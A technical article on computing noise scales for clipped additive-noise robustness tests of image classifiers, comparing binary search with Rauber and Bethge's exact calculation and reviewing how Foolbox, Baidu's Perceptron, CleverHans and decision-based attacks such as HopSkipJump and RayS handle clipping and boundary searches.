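A noise direction of all zeros has no solution either, unless the budget is also zero. Every scale gives a size of 0, and the naive formula divides by zero. Rauber and Bethge exclude this case in their problem statement. Gaussian noise practically never produces it, but noise that takes only a few discrete values can on a small input. A direction with nonzero components can also be useless, for example when every component would darken a pixel that is already black. Individual zero components are harmless if the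 code excludes them when computing the starting value of `high`.

The easiest mistake is to set `high` too low, which makes the search miss a reachable budget. On the interval [0, 0.4], the example search would converge to a scale of 0.4 and a size of 0.574, although a scale of 0.436 reaches the budget of 0.6. The check on size(high) catches this error but can't distinguish a bad interval from an unreachable budget. Comparing the budget with the ceiling distinguishes the two, and the ceiling takes only one pass to compute.

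If `high` is too large, the search wastes steps. The saturation scale in the pseudocode is always safe, but with Gaussian noise it can be very large, because a value whose noise component is almost zero needs a huge scale to reach its limit. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the median saturation scale is about 1,800, while an L2 budget of 5 needs a scale of only about 0.09. If the search starts from [0, 1,800], the first 14 midpoints are all too large. `low` is still 0 at that point, so a search that stopped there would return the original image with no noise.

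A better approach starts at the naive scale, which is never too large, and doubles it until the effective size exceeds the budget. The correct scale then lies between the last two scales tried, and halving that interval k times finds it with a relative error of at most 1/2ᵏ. In the four-value example, doubling 0.3 once gives 0.6, where the effective size is 0.648, so the binary search can start from [0.3, 0.6]. The tester should check the ceiling first, because otherwise the doubling may never end.

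Directions made only of +1 and −1 avoid the problem. If input values range from 0 to 1, a scale of 1 pushes every value to 0 or 1 after clipping. Chen and Gu (2020) use such directions in *RayS*. The largest upper end their search allows corresponds to exactly this scale, though the only reason they give is to keep the interval finite.

Neural-network software usually processes many inputs in one batch, but every input needs its own scale. Suppose a batch contains the four-value input twice, once with the original noise direction and once with the reversed one. The exact scales are 0.436 and 0.3. Applying 0.436 to both would give the reversed copy an effective size of 0.872, which is 45% over the budget, while applying 0.3 to both would leave the original copy 27% short. The search therefore needs a separate `low` and `high` for each input, all updated in the same pass. A fixed number of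 halvings works well here because every input finishes at the same time.

### Searching on the model's decision

Decision-based attacks, which use only the class the model assigns to an input, also commonly use binary search to find the distance at which the model's answer changes from right to wrong. The loop is nearly identical to the search for a target size, but it tests at each midpoint whether the model misclassifies the image. With this test, the search takes more computation and is no longer guaranteed to find the right answer.

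*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) is a well-known example. It starts with an image that the model already misclassifies and blends it with the original. At each step, the attack queries the model once at the midpoint and keeps the half of the path on which the model's prediction changes. It returns the upper end of the final interval, which is misclassified, because a decision-based attack must end with an image that fools the model. The search for a target size returns the lower end instead.

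Clipping doesn't change the images along this path as long as the misclassified image is within the valid range, because every blend of two valid images is valid. The L2 distance from the original is therefore exactly proportional to the blending weight. When an attack adds scaled noise instead, clipping can break this proportionality.

Repeated binary searches use many queries. HopSkipJump estimates gradients at boundary points, so it must locate those points precisely, and more precisely for larger inputs. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, the documentation for an older version of the library, gives the stopping threshold as γ/d^1.5 for L2 and γ/d² for L∞, where d is the number of input values and γ is 1 by default. For a CIFAR-10 image, narrowing a blending interval of width 1 to these thresholds takes 18 queries for L2 and 24 for L∞. The library runs 64 rounds by default, so the L2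 boundary searches alone use more than 1,100 queries per image, not counting those used to estimate gradients.

Such numbers matter when the model is a commercial service. At the time, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. Later attacks have tried to save queries by searching less:

- Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, note that each measurement of the distance to the boundary takes tens of queries. To compare a new direction with the current one, they make a single query at the current distance. If the model is already wrong there, the new direction is better. Their attack needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best methods they compared it with.
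- *ADBA* (2024) compares directions using approximate boundary distances. It argues that precision is wasted early in an attack, when most directions are far from the best one and their boundaries lie beyond the budget anyway.
- *Triangle Attack* (2021) tested the effect of adding binary-search steps to each round of its attack. With a fixed total number of queries, the success rate was highest with no such steps and generally fell as their number grew.

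The more serious difference is that a model can be wrong at one scale and right at a larger one, even though the effective size never falls as the scale rises. Suppose that in some noise direction a model is wrong between 0.2 and 0.3, right between 0.3 and 0.6, and wrong from 0.6 upwards. A binary search from [0, 1] tests 0.5, where the model is right, and discards everything below it. It then tests 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 and closes on 0.6. The model's first error is at 0.2, so the search makes it look three times as robust as it is in this direction.

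Cheng, Singh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that binary search "only works in a small local region". For the general case, they refer to an earlier method from *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018), which moves outward from the original image in small equal steps until the model makes a mistake, then runs a binary search within the last step. Steps of 0.1 or less would find the errors between 0.2 and 0.3 in the example. The method can still miss a stretch of errors shorter than one step, and smaller steps require more queries.

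Once the earlier method has a good estimate of the distance, it saves queries by widening an interval around that estimate, 1% at a time, until the answer changes within the interval. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which covers attacks on tabular-data models, similarly expands a search radius until the label changes, then bisects between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one.

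Shortcuts can make the ordering problem worse. RayS keeps the shortest successful distance found so far and makes one query at that distance in each new direction. If the model answers correctly, RayS drops the direction, assuming that its boundary is further away. With a best distance of 0.5, it would drop the direction in the example, even though errors begin at 0.2. Chen and Gu accept this risk in return for fewer queries. Even so, RayS showed that some defences were less robust than they had appeared under seemingly stronger attacks, with robust accuracy up to 28% lower than under PGD.

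Targeted attacks try to make the model choose one particular wrong class, and there is even less reason to expect a single change of answer along their path. *Closing the Gap* (2023) observes that early in such an attack the images are so distorted that the boundary found may separate the target class from a third class rather than from the original one. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) test each candidate direction with one query and acknowledge that a direction they discard "may be feasible at another radius". To find out which directions worked at some radius, they scanned 200 radii in each direction, clipping the image every time. With 5,000 test images, this scan takes up to a million queries for each way of choosing directions on each dataset.

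Searching on the model's decision is still the right way to run a minimum-size test, because the only way to find out which perturbations fool the model is to run it on them. Foolbox currently offers an attack that reduces an image's contrast using either a binary search, with 15 steps by default, or a linear search, with 1,000. The binary search locates a boundary far more precisely with far fewer queries, but the linear search is much less likely to miss a boundary at a smaller perturbation.

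Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.additive_noise* (2019) steps through as many as 10,000 rising noise levels, clipping each noisy image and querying the model until it makes a mistake. A binary search could reach the same resolution in 14 queries if a model that failed at one level also failed at every higher level. There is even less reason to expect that here, because the code draws fresh noise at every level, so one draw can fail to fool the model at a high level even though a more effective draw would have fooled it at a lower one.

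## What early attack libraries searched for

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge included noise attacks in Foolbox, their attack library, from its first release in 2017. Rauber and Bethge write that these attacks dealt with clipping "iteratively and approximately using a binary search over the scale of the perturbation". Foolbox's paper and manuals instead describe a search for the smallest noise that fools the model. At least in later versions, this search tried noise levels in increasing order. Because it doesn't aim for a particular noise size, clipping can't make it miss one.

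### The conflicting accounts of Foolbox

The 2017 paper by Rauber and colleagues describes the uniform and Gaussian noise attacks with the same sentence: "A line-search is performed internally to find minimal adversarial perturbations." The line search could have been a binary search, but its stated goal was to find the smallest perturbation that fools the model, not one of a chosen size.

According to the documentation for Foolbox 1.8, both attacks gradually raise the standard deviation of the noise until the model misclassifies the image. The user supplies either a list of noise levels or the number of levels to try between 0 and 1, which is 1,000 by default. The documentation for Foolbox 2.3 and for the old attacks kept in Foolbox 2.4 describes the same procedure. None of these versions has a setting for the size the noise should reach. The attacks accept a threshold, but it only ends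 the search early once a small enough perturbation has fooled the model.

| Foolbox version | Noise attacks as documented |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (2017 paper) | Line search for the smallest noise that fools the model |
| 1.8, 2.3 and 2.4 | Up to 1,000 rising levels, until the model makes a mistake |
| 3.0.2 | Noise of one fixed size, with no search |
| 3.1.0 | Adds noise attacks that correct for clipping |

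Foolbox's manuals mention binary search where the library used it. In version 2.3, *Gradient-based attacks* lists a binary-search option for attacks that take repeated gradient steps. The option is on by default, with 20 search steps, and adjusts the budget and step size together. The noise attacks have no such option.

Contrast reduction, an attack that fades an image toward a single grey, gives a further clue because the 2017 paper describes its search in exactly the same words as the noise attacks' search. In Foolbox 1.8, the attack tried 1,000 contrast levels in turn. By version 3.0.2, Foolbox offered linear and binary contrast searches as separate attacks, and the linear one, with 1,000 steps, matches the older attack.

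The copy of the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* lists both noise attacks in the first official release and announces the 2017 paper with version 0.8.0. It records no change to how the noise attacks search between versions 0.8.0 and 1.8.0. But several entries include unspecified bug fixes or "minor changes", so the developers could have replaced a binary search without recording it. The 2017 source code would show whether they did.

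Rauber and Bethge's account agrees with the manuals that the search was iterative, approximate and over the scale of the noise. It conflicts with them only in calling the search "binary". Rauber led the work on both papers and published most of the releases, so the statement is some evidence that the search was binary. But it is one sentence of background in a report about something else, while the manuals describe the software in detail over several versions. Rauber and Bethge most likely wrote "binary search" by mistake when describing the rising sweep.

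### Why a rising sweep needs no correction

A rising sweep over the noise scale handles clipping correctly if the tester measures the clipped image that the model received. In the four-value example, the values can move by 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 before being clipped, and the noise direction has norm 2. Suppose the model makes a mistake once the effective size reaches 0.5, and the tester raises the scale in steps of 0.01.

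At a scale of 0.34 the effective size is 0.491, and the model is still right. At 0.35 the four values move by 0, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.35, the effective size is 0.505, and the model is wrong. The tester reports 0.505, which exceeds the true threshold only because of the step size. Reporting the nominal size of 0.70 instead would make the model look about 40% more robust in this direction than it is.

Clipping therefore only adds a few steps to the sweep. If it removes part of the noise, the sweep continues to a larger scale until enough noise remains. In this sense the early attacks solved the problem, as Rauber and Bethge write, without calculating how much noise clipping had removed.

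Foolbox's design suits this approach. Rauber and colleagues define a perturbation's size as the distance between the original input and the one that fools the model, and Foolbox stores the smallest such distance it finds. If an attack clips its images before passing them on, the stored distance is the effective size.

The manuals give mean squared distance as the default measure. This is the average squared change per value, with each change first divided by the width of the valid range. For a range from 0 to 1, it equals the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, so clipping reduces it by a larger percentage than it reduces the L2 norm. On a typical MNIST digit, clipping small noise reduces its L2 norm by 23% to 29% and its mean squared distance by 40% to 50%.

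A sweep is a poor substitute for a fixed-budget attack. It can show that an image is not robust at a budget of 0.6, because noise of size 0.505 fooled the model. But it may need 1,000 queries for an image that a fixed-budget attack would test with one. It also doesn't produce noise of size 0.6, which a researcher would need to train a model on such noise or measure how often it causes mistakes. For these purposes, the scale has to be chosen to give noise of the required size, and the simple formula relating scale to size doesn't hold when the noise is clipped.

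Foolbox's noise attacks began to have this problem in version 3.0, which the developers rewrote from scratch. In version 3.0.2, the L2 attacks drew noise "with a fixed L2 size", and the repeated versions made 100 draws by default. The user now chose the size, and the attacks didn't search over sizes to make up for what clipping removed. The documentation doesn't specify whether the fixed size applies before or after clipping. It probably applies before, because version 3.1.0 added clipping-aware attacks and Foolbox still lists both kinds, which would make little sense if the plain attacks already reached their stated size after clipping.

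### The noise code in Perceptron

Perceptron is a robustness benchmark from the Chinese technology company Baidu. *Advbox* (2020), the paper on Baidu's wider attack toolbox, describes it as an independently developed sub-project for testing image classifiers, object detectors and commercial cloud services. Parts of Perceptron closely match Foolbox, so "independently" may only mean separately from the rest of the toolbox.

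Perceptron's description of its additive-noise test is almost word for word the one in Foolbox 1.8. Another file, Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.blended_noise* (2019), contains a warning that "BlendedUniformNoiseAttack" has failed, which is the name of a Foolbox attack. Baidu's own version is called BlendedUniformNoiseMetric. Baidu's programmers probably adapted Foolbox's code, but they set the default to 10,000 noise levels instead of 1,000 and may have changed the calculations too. The details below are therefore evidence only about Perceptron.

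For each level ε from 0.0001 to 1, Baidu's additive-noise code does the following on an image with values from 0 to 1:

1. It draws new noise. Uniform noise lies between −ε and ε, and Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of ε/√3, which matches that of the uniform noise.
2. It multiplies the noise by ε again.
3. It adds the result to the image and clips it.
4. It queries the model and, by default, stops at the first mistake.

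For other valid ranges, the code multiplies the noise by the width of the range. Foolbox scales its gradient attacks the same way, so that a setting has the same effect whether values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

Because steps 1 and 2 both multiply by ε, the standard deviation of the noise is ε²/√3 instead of ε/√3.

| Level (ε) | Standard deviation if multiplied once | Actual standard deviation |
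|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.144 |
| 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

The 10,000 levels are evenly spaced, but level k gives uniform noise with a maximum of (k/10,000)², so the gap between neighbouring maximums grows steadily from about 0.00000003 at the bottom to 0.0002 at the top. Multiplying by the level only once would make every gap 0.0001. Half of the levels cover the weakest quarter of the range, more finely than a single multiplication would, and the other half cover the remaining three quarters more coarsely.

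This spacing helps a minimum-size test by giving it finer steps. Near a maximum of 0.01, neighbouring levels differ by about 0.2%, compared with 1% for even spacing. However, the sweep takes 1,000 queries to reach that maximum, instead of 100. Its first 442 levels each add less than half a grey step to an image stored with 256 shades, compared with the first 19 under even spacing.

The squaring misleads anyone who supplies a list of levels, because the code's documentation describes them as standard deviations (of "the Gaussian blur", apparently a leftover from another test). A tester who asks for 0.38, the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, gets a standard deviation of 0.083, which is close to that benchmark's weakest level. The squaring doesn't distort the measured size of a perturbation, which is computed from the clipped image and not from the level.

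The code draws new noise at every level, so using more levels gives it more attempts as well as finer steps. Suppose uniform noise with a maximum between 0.09 and 0.1 fools a model on 1% of draws. With 10,000 levels, the code makes 162 draws in that interval and has about an 80% chance of at least one success. With 1,000 levels, it makes 16 draws and has a 15% chance.

Two testers could thus report different robustness for the same model just because they used different numbers of levels. Rauber and colleagues ask Foolbox users to report the library's version and any settings they changed from the defaults. Reproducing a sweep like Baidu's requires the same information.

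The sweep also ends before the noise reaches its ceiling. At the highest level, uniform noise lies between −1 and 1. If a value can move a distance r in one direction before it is clipped, noise in that direction contributes r²/2 − r³/3 to the expected squared change. The distances in the two directions add up to 1, so the two contributions always sum to 1/6, compared with 1/3 without clipping.

At the top level, clipping halves the noise's squared L2 size, which reduces its L2 size by 29%, whatever the brightness of the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest uniform noise in the default sweep has an effective L2 size of about 22.6. The ceiling for such images ranges from 27.7 for mid-grey to 39.2 for black, so a larger scale might still fool a model that withstands the whole sweep.

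### CleverHans and uniform L∞ noise

The noise attack in CleverHans adds a separate random number between −ε and ε to each input value and returns the result, without any search. The default ε is 0.3. The code stops with an error for any norm other than L∞.

With this restriction, clipping hardly changes the stated size of the noise, but it still weakens the disturbance. On an all-black image of 784 pixels, noise with ε = 0.3 has a typical L2 size of 4.85 before clipping and 3.43 after.

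Clipping is also optional in CleverHans. The tester has to supply both limits of the valid range for the attack to clip. If both are missing, the attack adds the noise without clipping. The noise then keeps its full size, but the model may receive values that no real image contains.

The documentation describes the attack as picking "a random point in the attacker's action space". Clipping makes this choice uneven over the allowed images, because half of all draws for a black pixel leave it exactly black. A tester could avoid this by drawing each value uniformly from the valid part of the interval from x − ε to x + ε. A black pixel would then move by anything from 0 to ε, and its expected squared change would be ε²/3, the same as for unclipped noise. However, black pixels would brighten by ε/2 on average, instead of the ε/4 that clipping gives.

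### Blending with a noise image

Another way to avoid clipping is to mix the original image x with a random image u whose values are all valid:

(1 − ε)·x + ε·u.

As with the blends in HopSkipJump, the result never leaves the valid range, and its distance from the original is exactly proportional to ε. Baidu's blending code clips the result only to remove tiny rounding errors.

A tester finds the weight for a given size by dividing the size by ‖u − x‖. For example, the distance between the four-value input (0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4) and the noise image (0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1) is √1.1, or about 1.049, so an L2 budget of 0.6 needs a weight of 0.6/1.049, or about 0.572. The tester doesn't need to search unless the budget is larger than the distance, in which case this noise image cannot reach the budget.

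The drawback is that a blend does more than add noise. The change splits into two parts:

ε(u − x) = ε(u − ½) + ε(½ − x).

Blending an image with noise adds random noise centred on zero and fades the image toward mid-grey, which lowers its contrast. If the noise is uniform, fading accounts for half of the expected squared change when pixel values are spread evenly, and for three quarters on a black image. The change is entirely noise only when the image is mid-grey. A model that fails on a blended image may therefore be sensitive to low contrast rather than to noise. A tester can check by running Foolbox's contrast-reduction attack, which fades the image without adding noise.

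Blending also cannot change an image as much as additive noise can. At full weight it replaces the original image with the noise image, so the largest possible change is the distance between the two. For CIFAR-10 images and uniform noise, this L2 distance is typically 16.0 for a mid-grey image, 22.6 for an image with evenly spread values and 32.0 for a black image, all below the corresponding limits for additive noise.

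Baidu's code first draws up to 1,000 noise images, looking for one that the model assigns to a wrong class. According to a comment in the code, models tend to put all random noise images in the same class, so an image that already belongs to that class may need many draws. The code then keeps that noise image and raises the blending weight in up to 10,000 steps. Because the model misclassifies the noise image at full weight, the sweep is guaranteed to end in a mistake, unlike in the additive version. If all 1,000 draws fail, the code issues a warning and continues with the last one.

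This guarantee makes blending useful for starting other attacks. Foolbox uses it by default to start the Boundary Attack, which must begin with a misclassified image and then moves it closer to the original.

### Lowering the contrast first

A tester can also apply the two parts of a blend separately, first lowering the contrast and then adding noise. If the original pixel values range from 0 to 1, reducing the contrast to a fraction c around mid-grey leaves a gap of at least (1 − c)/2 at each end of the range, so uniform noise up to that size never needs clipping. The limit is 0.25 at 50% contrast and 0.4 at the 20% contrast used in SATBench.

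Blending with weight ε is a special case that lowers the contrast to 1 − ε and adds uniform noise of up to ε/2, the largest amount that fits without clipping. Because ε sets both, more noise always means less contrast. Researchers who set the contrast separately can hold it constant while varying the noise, and can measure how well people or models do on the faded images without noise.

Lowering the contrast before adding noise works well in perception experiments, where the faded image can serve as the starting point. It is much less suitable for an attack whose budget is measured from the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image with evenly spread values, lowering the contrast to 20% by itself changes the image by an L2 distance of about 12.8. A fixed-budget attack that is meant to add only noise to the original image still has to clip, so it needs the noise scale that makes the perturbation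 the right size after clipping.

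## The exact calculation that replaced the search

The square of the clipped noise's effective size is a piecewise linear function of η², where η is the noise scale. The slope changes wherever a value saturates. Rauber and Bethge used this fact to replace the binary search with a direct calculation, which finds the linear segment where the squared size reaches ε² and then solves for η.

### Straight lines between breakpoints

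After clipping, value number i moves by min(η|δᵢ|, roomᵢ). Squaring these movements and adding them up gives

(effective size)² = Σ min(δᵢ²η², roomᵢ²).

Each term rises in proportion to η², with slope δᵢ², until the value saturates at its breakpoint, η² = roomᵢ²/δᵢ². Beyond that, the term stays at roomᵢ². The sum is therefore linear in η² between neighbouring breakpoints, with a slope equal to the sum of δᵢ² over the unsaturated values. This slope falls as values saturate and reaches zero at the ceiling.

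The argument also covers other norms. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the absolute changes, so p = 1 gives L1 and p = 2 gives L2. For any finite p of at least 1,

(effective size)ᵖ = Σ min(|δᵢ|ᵖηᵖ, roomᵢᵖ),

which is piecewise linear in ηᵖ. In the L1 norm, this means that the size itself is piecewise linear in the scale.

### The algorithm line by line

Rauber and Bethge print the L2 version as a dozen lines of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. In condensed form, with the breakpoint and total before the first position both set to 0, it is:

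```
exact_scale(x, δ, ε):
    roomᵢ  ← 1 − xᵢ if δᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise xᵢ
    breakᵢ ← roomᵢ² / δᵢ²
    sort the values by break, smallest first
    slopeⱼ ← sum of δ² over sorted positions j to n
    totalⱼ ← totalⱼ₋₁ + slopeⱼ · (breakⱼ − breakⱼ₋₁)
    j      ← first position where totalⱼ ≥ ε²
    return √(breakⱼ − (totalⱼ − ε²) / slopeⱼ)
```

Sorting orders the values by the scale at which they saturate. In the segment that ends at breakpoint j, the values from position j onwards have not yet saturated, so `slope` is the sum of their δ². `total` is the squared effective size at each breakpoint, which equals the previous total plus the slope times the width of the segment.

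The first total that is at least ε² marks the end of the line segment that contains the answer. The squared size at that breakpoint may be too large by totalⱼ − ε². Dividing this excess by the segment's slope gives how far to move back to find η², and taking the square root gives η.

In the four-value example, the rooms are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and every δᵢ² is 1. The algorithm computes:

| Starting value | Breakpoint in η² | Slope before it | Running total |
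|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.42 |

The budget of 0.6 requires a squared size of 0.36, which lies between 0.33 and 0.42. So η² = 0.25 − (0.42 − 0.36)/1 = 0.19, and the scale η is about 0.436. The four values then move by 0, 0.1, η and 0.4, whose squares add up to exactly 0.36.

The table doesn't depend on the budget, so a tester can reuse it for other budgets. For a budget of 0.5, the squared size is 0.25, which lies on the line that ends at 0.33, so η² = 0.16 − (0.33 − 0.25)/2 = 0.12. Testing one noise draw at 20 budgets takes one sort and 20 lookups, whereas binary search would have to restart for each budget.

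For other norms, Rauber and Bethge replace the squares and the square root with the matching power and root. In L1, the example's breakpoints are the scales 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, with running totals of 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. To reach an L1 budget of 0.8, the scale must be 0.4 − (0.9 − 0.8)/2 = 0.35. The naive scale of 0.2 would give an L1 norm of only 0.5.

### Zeros, unreachable budgets and rounding

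A zero entry in the noise direction never changes the corresponding input value, so the derivation leaves it out. The printed code keeps it and divides by zero. In NumPy this produces a warning and an infinite or undefined breakpoint, which the sort puts last. If the noise can reach the budget, the code finds the correct answer before it gets to these entries.

Entries that are nearly zero have huge breakpoints, which can delay a binary search but don't slow this calculation.

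If the budget is above the ceiling, no solution exists, and the printed code doesn't handle this case. With a budget of 0.7 in the example, the target of 0.49 is larger than every running total, so the code tries to read the first item of an empty list and stops with an error. An error is safer than the normal-looking scale that an unguarded binary search would return, but a single noise draw with too low a ceiling could interrupt a long experiment.

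A fallback is easy to add because the last valid total is the square of the ceiling. If that total is below ε², the code can return the last finite breakpoint's scale, 0.5 in the example, and record the size reached. The same check helps when the budget is exactly at the ceiling, where rounding could leave the last total slightly below ε².

Rounding can also put the final noise slightly over the budget. A binary search that returns its lower bound has already checked that noise against the budget, but the exact calculation doesn't check its result. A test that enforces ε strictly should therefore allow a small tolerance or reduce the scale slightly.

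### The L∞ norm

The derivation excludes L∞ because that norm takes the largest movement instead of a sum. Its solution is simpler and needs no sort. Only values with room of at least ε can move by ε, and the one with the largest noise component gets there first. The smallest scale that meets the budget is therefore

η = ε / (largest |δᵢ| among values with roomᵢ ≥ ε).

At this scale, values with less room than ε move by less than ε, and the others move by at most ε. In the four-value example, two values have room for a budget of 0.3, and the scale is 0.3. Only one value has room for 0.45. No value has room for 0.6, so no scale reaches that budget. The L∞ ceiling is the largest room among the values that the noise moves, which is 0.5 in this example.

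If the first value to reach the budget has room of exactly ε, larger scales may also meet the budget. To find the largest valid scale, the same formula is used with roomᵢ > ε instead of roomᵢ ≥ ε. If no moving value has more room than ε, the scale has no upper limit.

### Whether the search is slow

Rauber and Bethge call the binary search slow, but they publish no timings, and operation counts don't show whether it is slower than sorting. Sorting n values takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons, or about 12 per value for a CIFAR-10 image and 17 for a 224×224 colour photograph. A binary search with 20 halvings updates each value 20 times. The work is similar, although the sort is a single library call and the halvings must run one after another.

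Research on computing sparsemax, a closely related problem, gives reasons to favour either method. Sparsemax turns a list of scores into probabilities by subtracting a threshold from each score and replacing negative results with zero, with the threshold set so that the results add up to 1. Like the noise scale, the threshold is a single unknown in a sum of terms whose graphs each bend once. Programs find it by sorting the scores or by binary search (also called bisection).

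In *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) wrote an exact sorting algorithm for a variant of sparsemax and argued that it could be faster and more accurate than bisection. Their code sorts only the largest scores, and on graphics processors (GPUs) it ran nearly as fast as softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities. Partial sorting would also suit the calculation of the noise scale, which needs the breakpoints in order only up to the answer.

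By contrast, Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *AdaSplash-2*, consider sorting less attractive on GPUs because it takes a lot of computation and is hard to merge with neighbouring operations. They also note that bisection needs repeated passes over the data. Their method computes attention, the step that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier word. Long texts have too many attention scores to keep in fast memory, so each pass has to compute them again. The method builds a rough histogram of the scores to get a starting threshold that is never too high, then typically reaches the exact answer in one or two refinements. A single noise vector is much smaller, which weakens the case against sorting it.

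Starting low and refining also works for the noise scale. Once a tester knows which values are saturated, one formula gives the answer:

η² = (ε² − S) / U.

S is the sum of the squared rooms of the saturated values, and U is the sum of δᵢ² over the others. In the four-value example, four halvings narrow the binary search to scales between 0.40625 and 0.4375. No other value starts to saturate in that interval, so the set of saturated values is already known. Then S = 0 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 and U = 1, which gives η² = 0.19 exactly.

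The tester can also skip the binary search. Starting at the naive scale, the tester notes which values are saturated, applies the formula, and repeats until no more values saturate:

| Scale | Saturated starting values | S | U | New η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0, 0.9 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.175 |
| 0.418 | 0, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.436 | 0, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.19 |

This is Newton's method, which extends a line at the current slope to the target, then recalculates the slope. It never overshoots here because the slope decreases with each step. Repeated rescaling reaches only 0.430 after three corrections.

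Real images also need few steps. For a photograph with evenly spread pixel values, Gaussian noise, and an L2 budget equivalent to a change of 0.2 per value, the naive scale leaves the noise about 11% short of the budget. Applying the formula once reduces the shortfall to 0.4%, and applying it again reduces it to less than 0.001%.

Sorting may well be faster than a 20-step binary search, but it has no clear advantage over two or three Newton steps. Either way, running the model takes most of the time in a noise attack.

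Rauber and Bethge expect the exact solution to make attacks more effective as well, but they report no success rates. A 20-step binary search already uses almost the whole noise budget, so the exact solution makes the attack barely any stronger.

Peters and colleagues mention the theoretical objection that bisection needs arbitrarily many steps to reach the exact answer on some inputs. For the noise scale, this can happen when two breakpoints almost coincide and the answer lies between them. The search then needs many steps to identify the saturated values, but the noise is already almost exactly the right size.

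### Whether the search is non-differentiable

The second complaint about binary search is that it is non-differentiable. The output of the search loop indeed has no useful gradient, but the exact scale does, and the formula for η² supplies it whichever method identified the saturated values. With those values held fixed:

- The scale rises with the budget at a rate of ε/(ηU).
- It changes with an unsaturated component δᵢ at a rate of −ηδᵢ/U.
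- It doesn't respond to small changes in the noise component of a saturated value.

In the example, the scale rises 1.38 times as fast as the budget, compared with 0.5 times if nothing were clipped. The difference arises because only one value can still change, so the whole increase has to come from it.

A programmer can therefore run any search without tracking gradients, then apply the formula once at the end with tracking switched on. Peters and colleagues' gradient formula for sparsemax also needs only the finished output, and uses only which probabilities are above zero, so the outputs (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same gradient. Sorting and bisection work equally well for training if they find the same nonzero entries.

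Rauber and Bethge's algorithm works in much the same way. The sorted order and the chosen position j are whole numbers without gradients, but the gradient passes through the arithmetic that uses them. The result is differentiable except at breakpoints, where the gradient jumps. In the example, when the budget passes 0.574, the value that started at 0.4 saturates and the scale begins to rise twice as fast with the budget. Many standard network operations have similar jumps in their gradients, and networks that use them can still be trained.

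Zero noise components cause a bigger practical problem during training. In a direct translation of the printed code, automatic differentiation can multiply zero by infinity and return an undefined gradient, even when the scale is correct. Removing the zero components before the division avoids this.

### Noise attacks in Foolbox 3.1 and later

Foolbox 3.1.0 made the calculation generally available. The library now has four corrected attacks, which use Gaussian or uniform noise and draw it either once or repeatedly. Its current documentation describes their noise as having "a fixed L2 size after clipping" and cites Rauber and Bethge's report. Each draw of noise needs its own scale because the breakpoints depend on the noise as well as the image.

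*Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the rewritten library, lists the clipping-aware noise attacks among those for which Foolbox provides the reference implementation. The uncorrected Gaussian attack keeps the name `L2AdditiveGaussianNoiseAttack`, and the corrected version is called `L2ClippingAwareAdditiveGaussianNoiseAttack`. If a paper says only that it used Foolbox's L2 Gaussian noise, readers can't tell which version it used, so they don't know how large the noise was after clipping.

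That choice is likely to remain for some time. An Ecosyste.ms record from June 2026 shows about 13,800 downloads of Foolbox in a month, although the latest release, 3.3.4, was more than two years old. The release notes after 3.1.0 mention no change to the clipping-aware attacks. Foolbox also has no Gaussian or uniform noise attack with an L1 budget, with or without the correction for clipping, even though the calculation covers L1 and clipping usually removes a larger share of the noise measured in L1 than in the other norms.

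### Training a noise generator through the rescaling

The gradient matters when the noise comes from a network that is being trained. Rusak and colleagues built a small generator that learns which kind of noise makes an image classifier fail most often. The generator takes Gaussian noise with the same shape as the image and outputs the noise direction δ. The exact calculation then scales δ so that the noise has a fixed L2 size after clipping. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase the classifier's error.

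The generator has four convolutional layers with 1×1 kernels, so each layer processes every pixel separately with the same weights. The noise at one pixel is therefore independent of the noise at any other, and the generator can't produce shapes or textures. Each of the first three layers produces 20 numbers per pixel and replaces negative values with zero, and the last produces one number per colour channel. A direct connection adds the input to the output, and the starting weights make the output Gaussian. For colour images, the generator has fewer than 1,000 weights.

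Fixing the size of the noise prevents the generator from strengthening the attack just by producing larger outputs. Doubling every component of δ halves the scale and leaves the final image unchanged. If training treated the scale as a constant, the gradient could still push the generator towards larger outputs, which the next rescaling would cancel. Including the scale in the gradient calculation removes this push, so training changes only the pattern of the noise.

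For ImageNet photographs, Rusak and colleagues set the size to 135, the average L2 size of the perturbation caused by Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. This is evidently the size after clipping, because such noise starts at about 194 on a 224×224 colour image, and clipping reduces it by about 30%, to 136, if pixel values are evenly spread. With naive scaling, Gaussian noise of nominal size 135 would have a size of only about 107 after clipping on such an image.

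They also added the noise before the usual preprocessing, which shifts and scales each colour channel by a different amount, so they could use a single valid range from 0 to 1. Adding the noise afterwards would require separate limits for each channel. The calculation could handle this by computing each value's room from its channel's limits.

To make a classifier more robust, they alternated between training it and training the generator. Half of each batch consisted of clean images, 30% carried noise from the current generator, and 20% carried noise from earlier versions so that the classifier would stay robust to them. They also replaced the generator with a newly trained one three times per pass through the training data, to keep it from getting stuck on one kind of noise.

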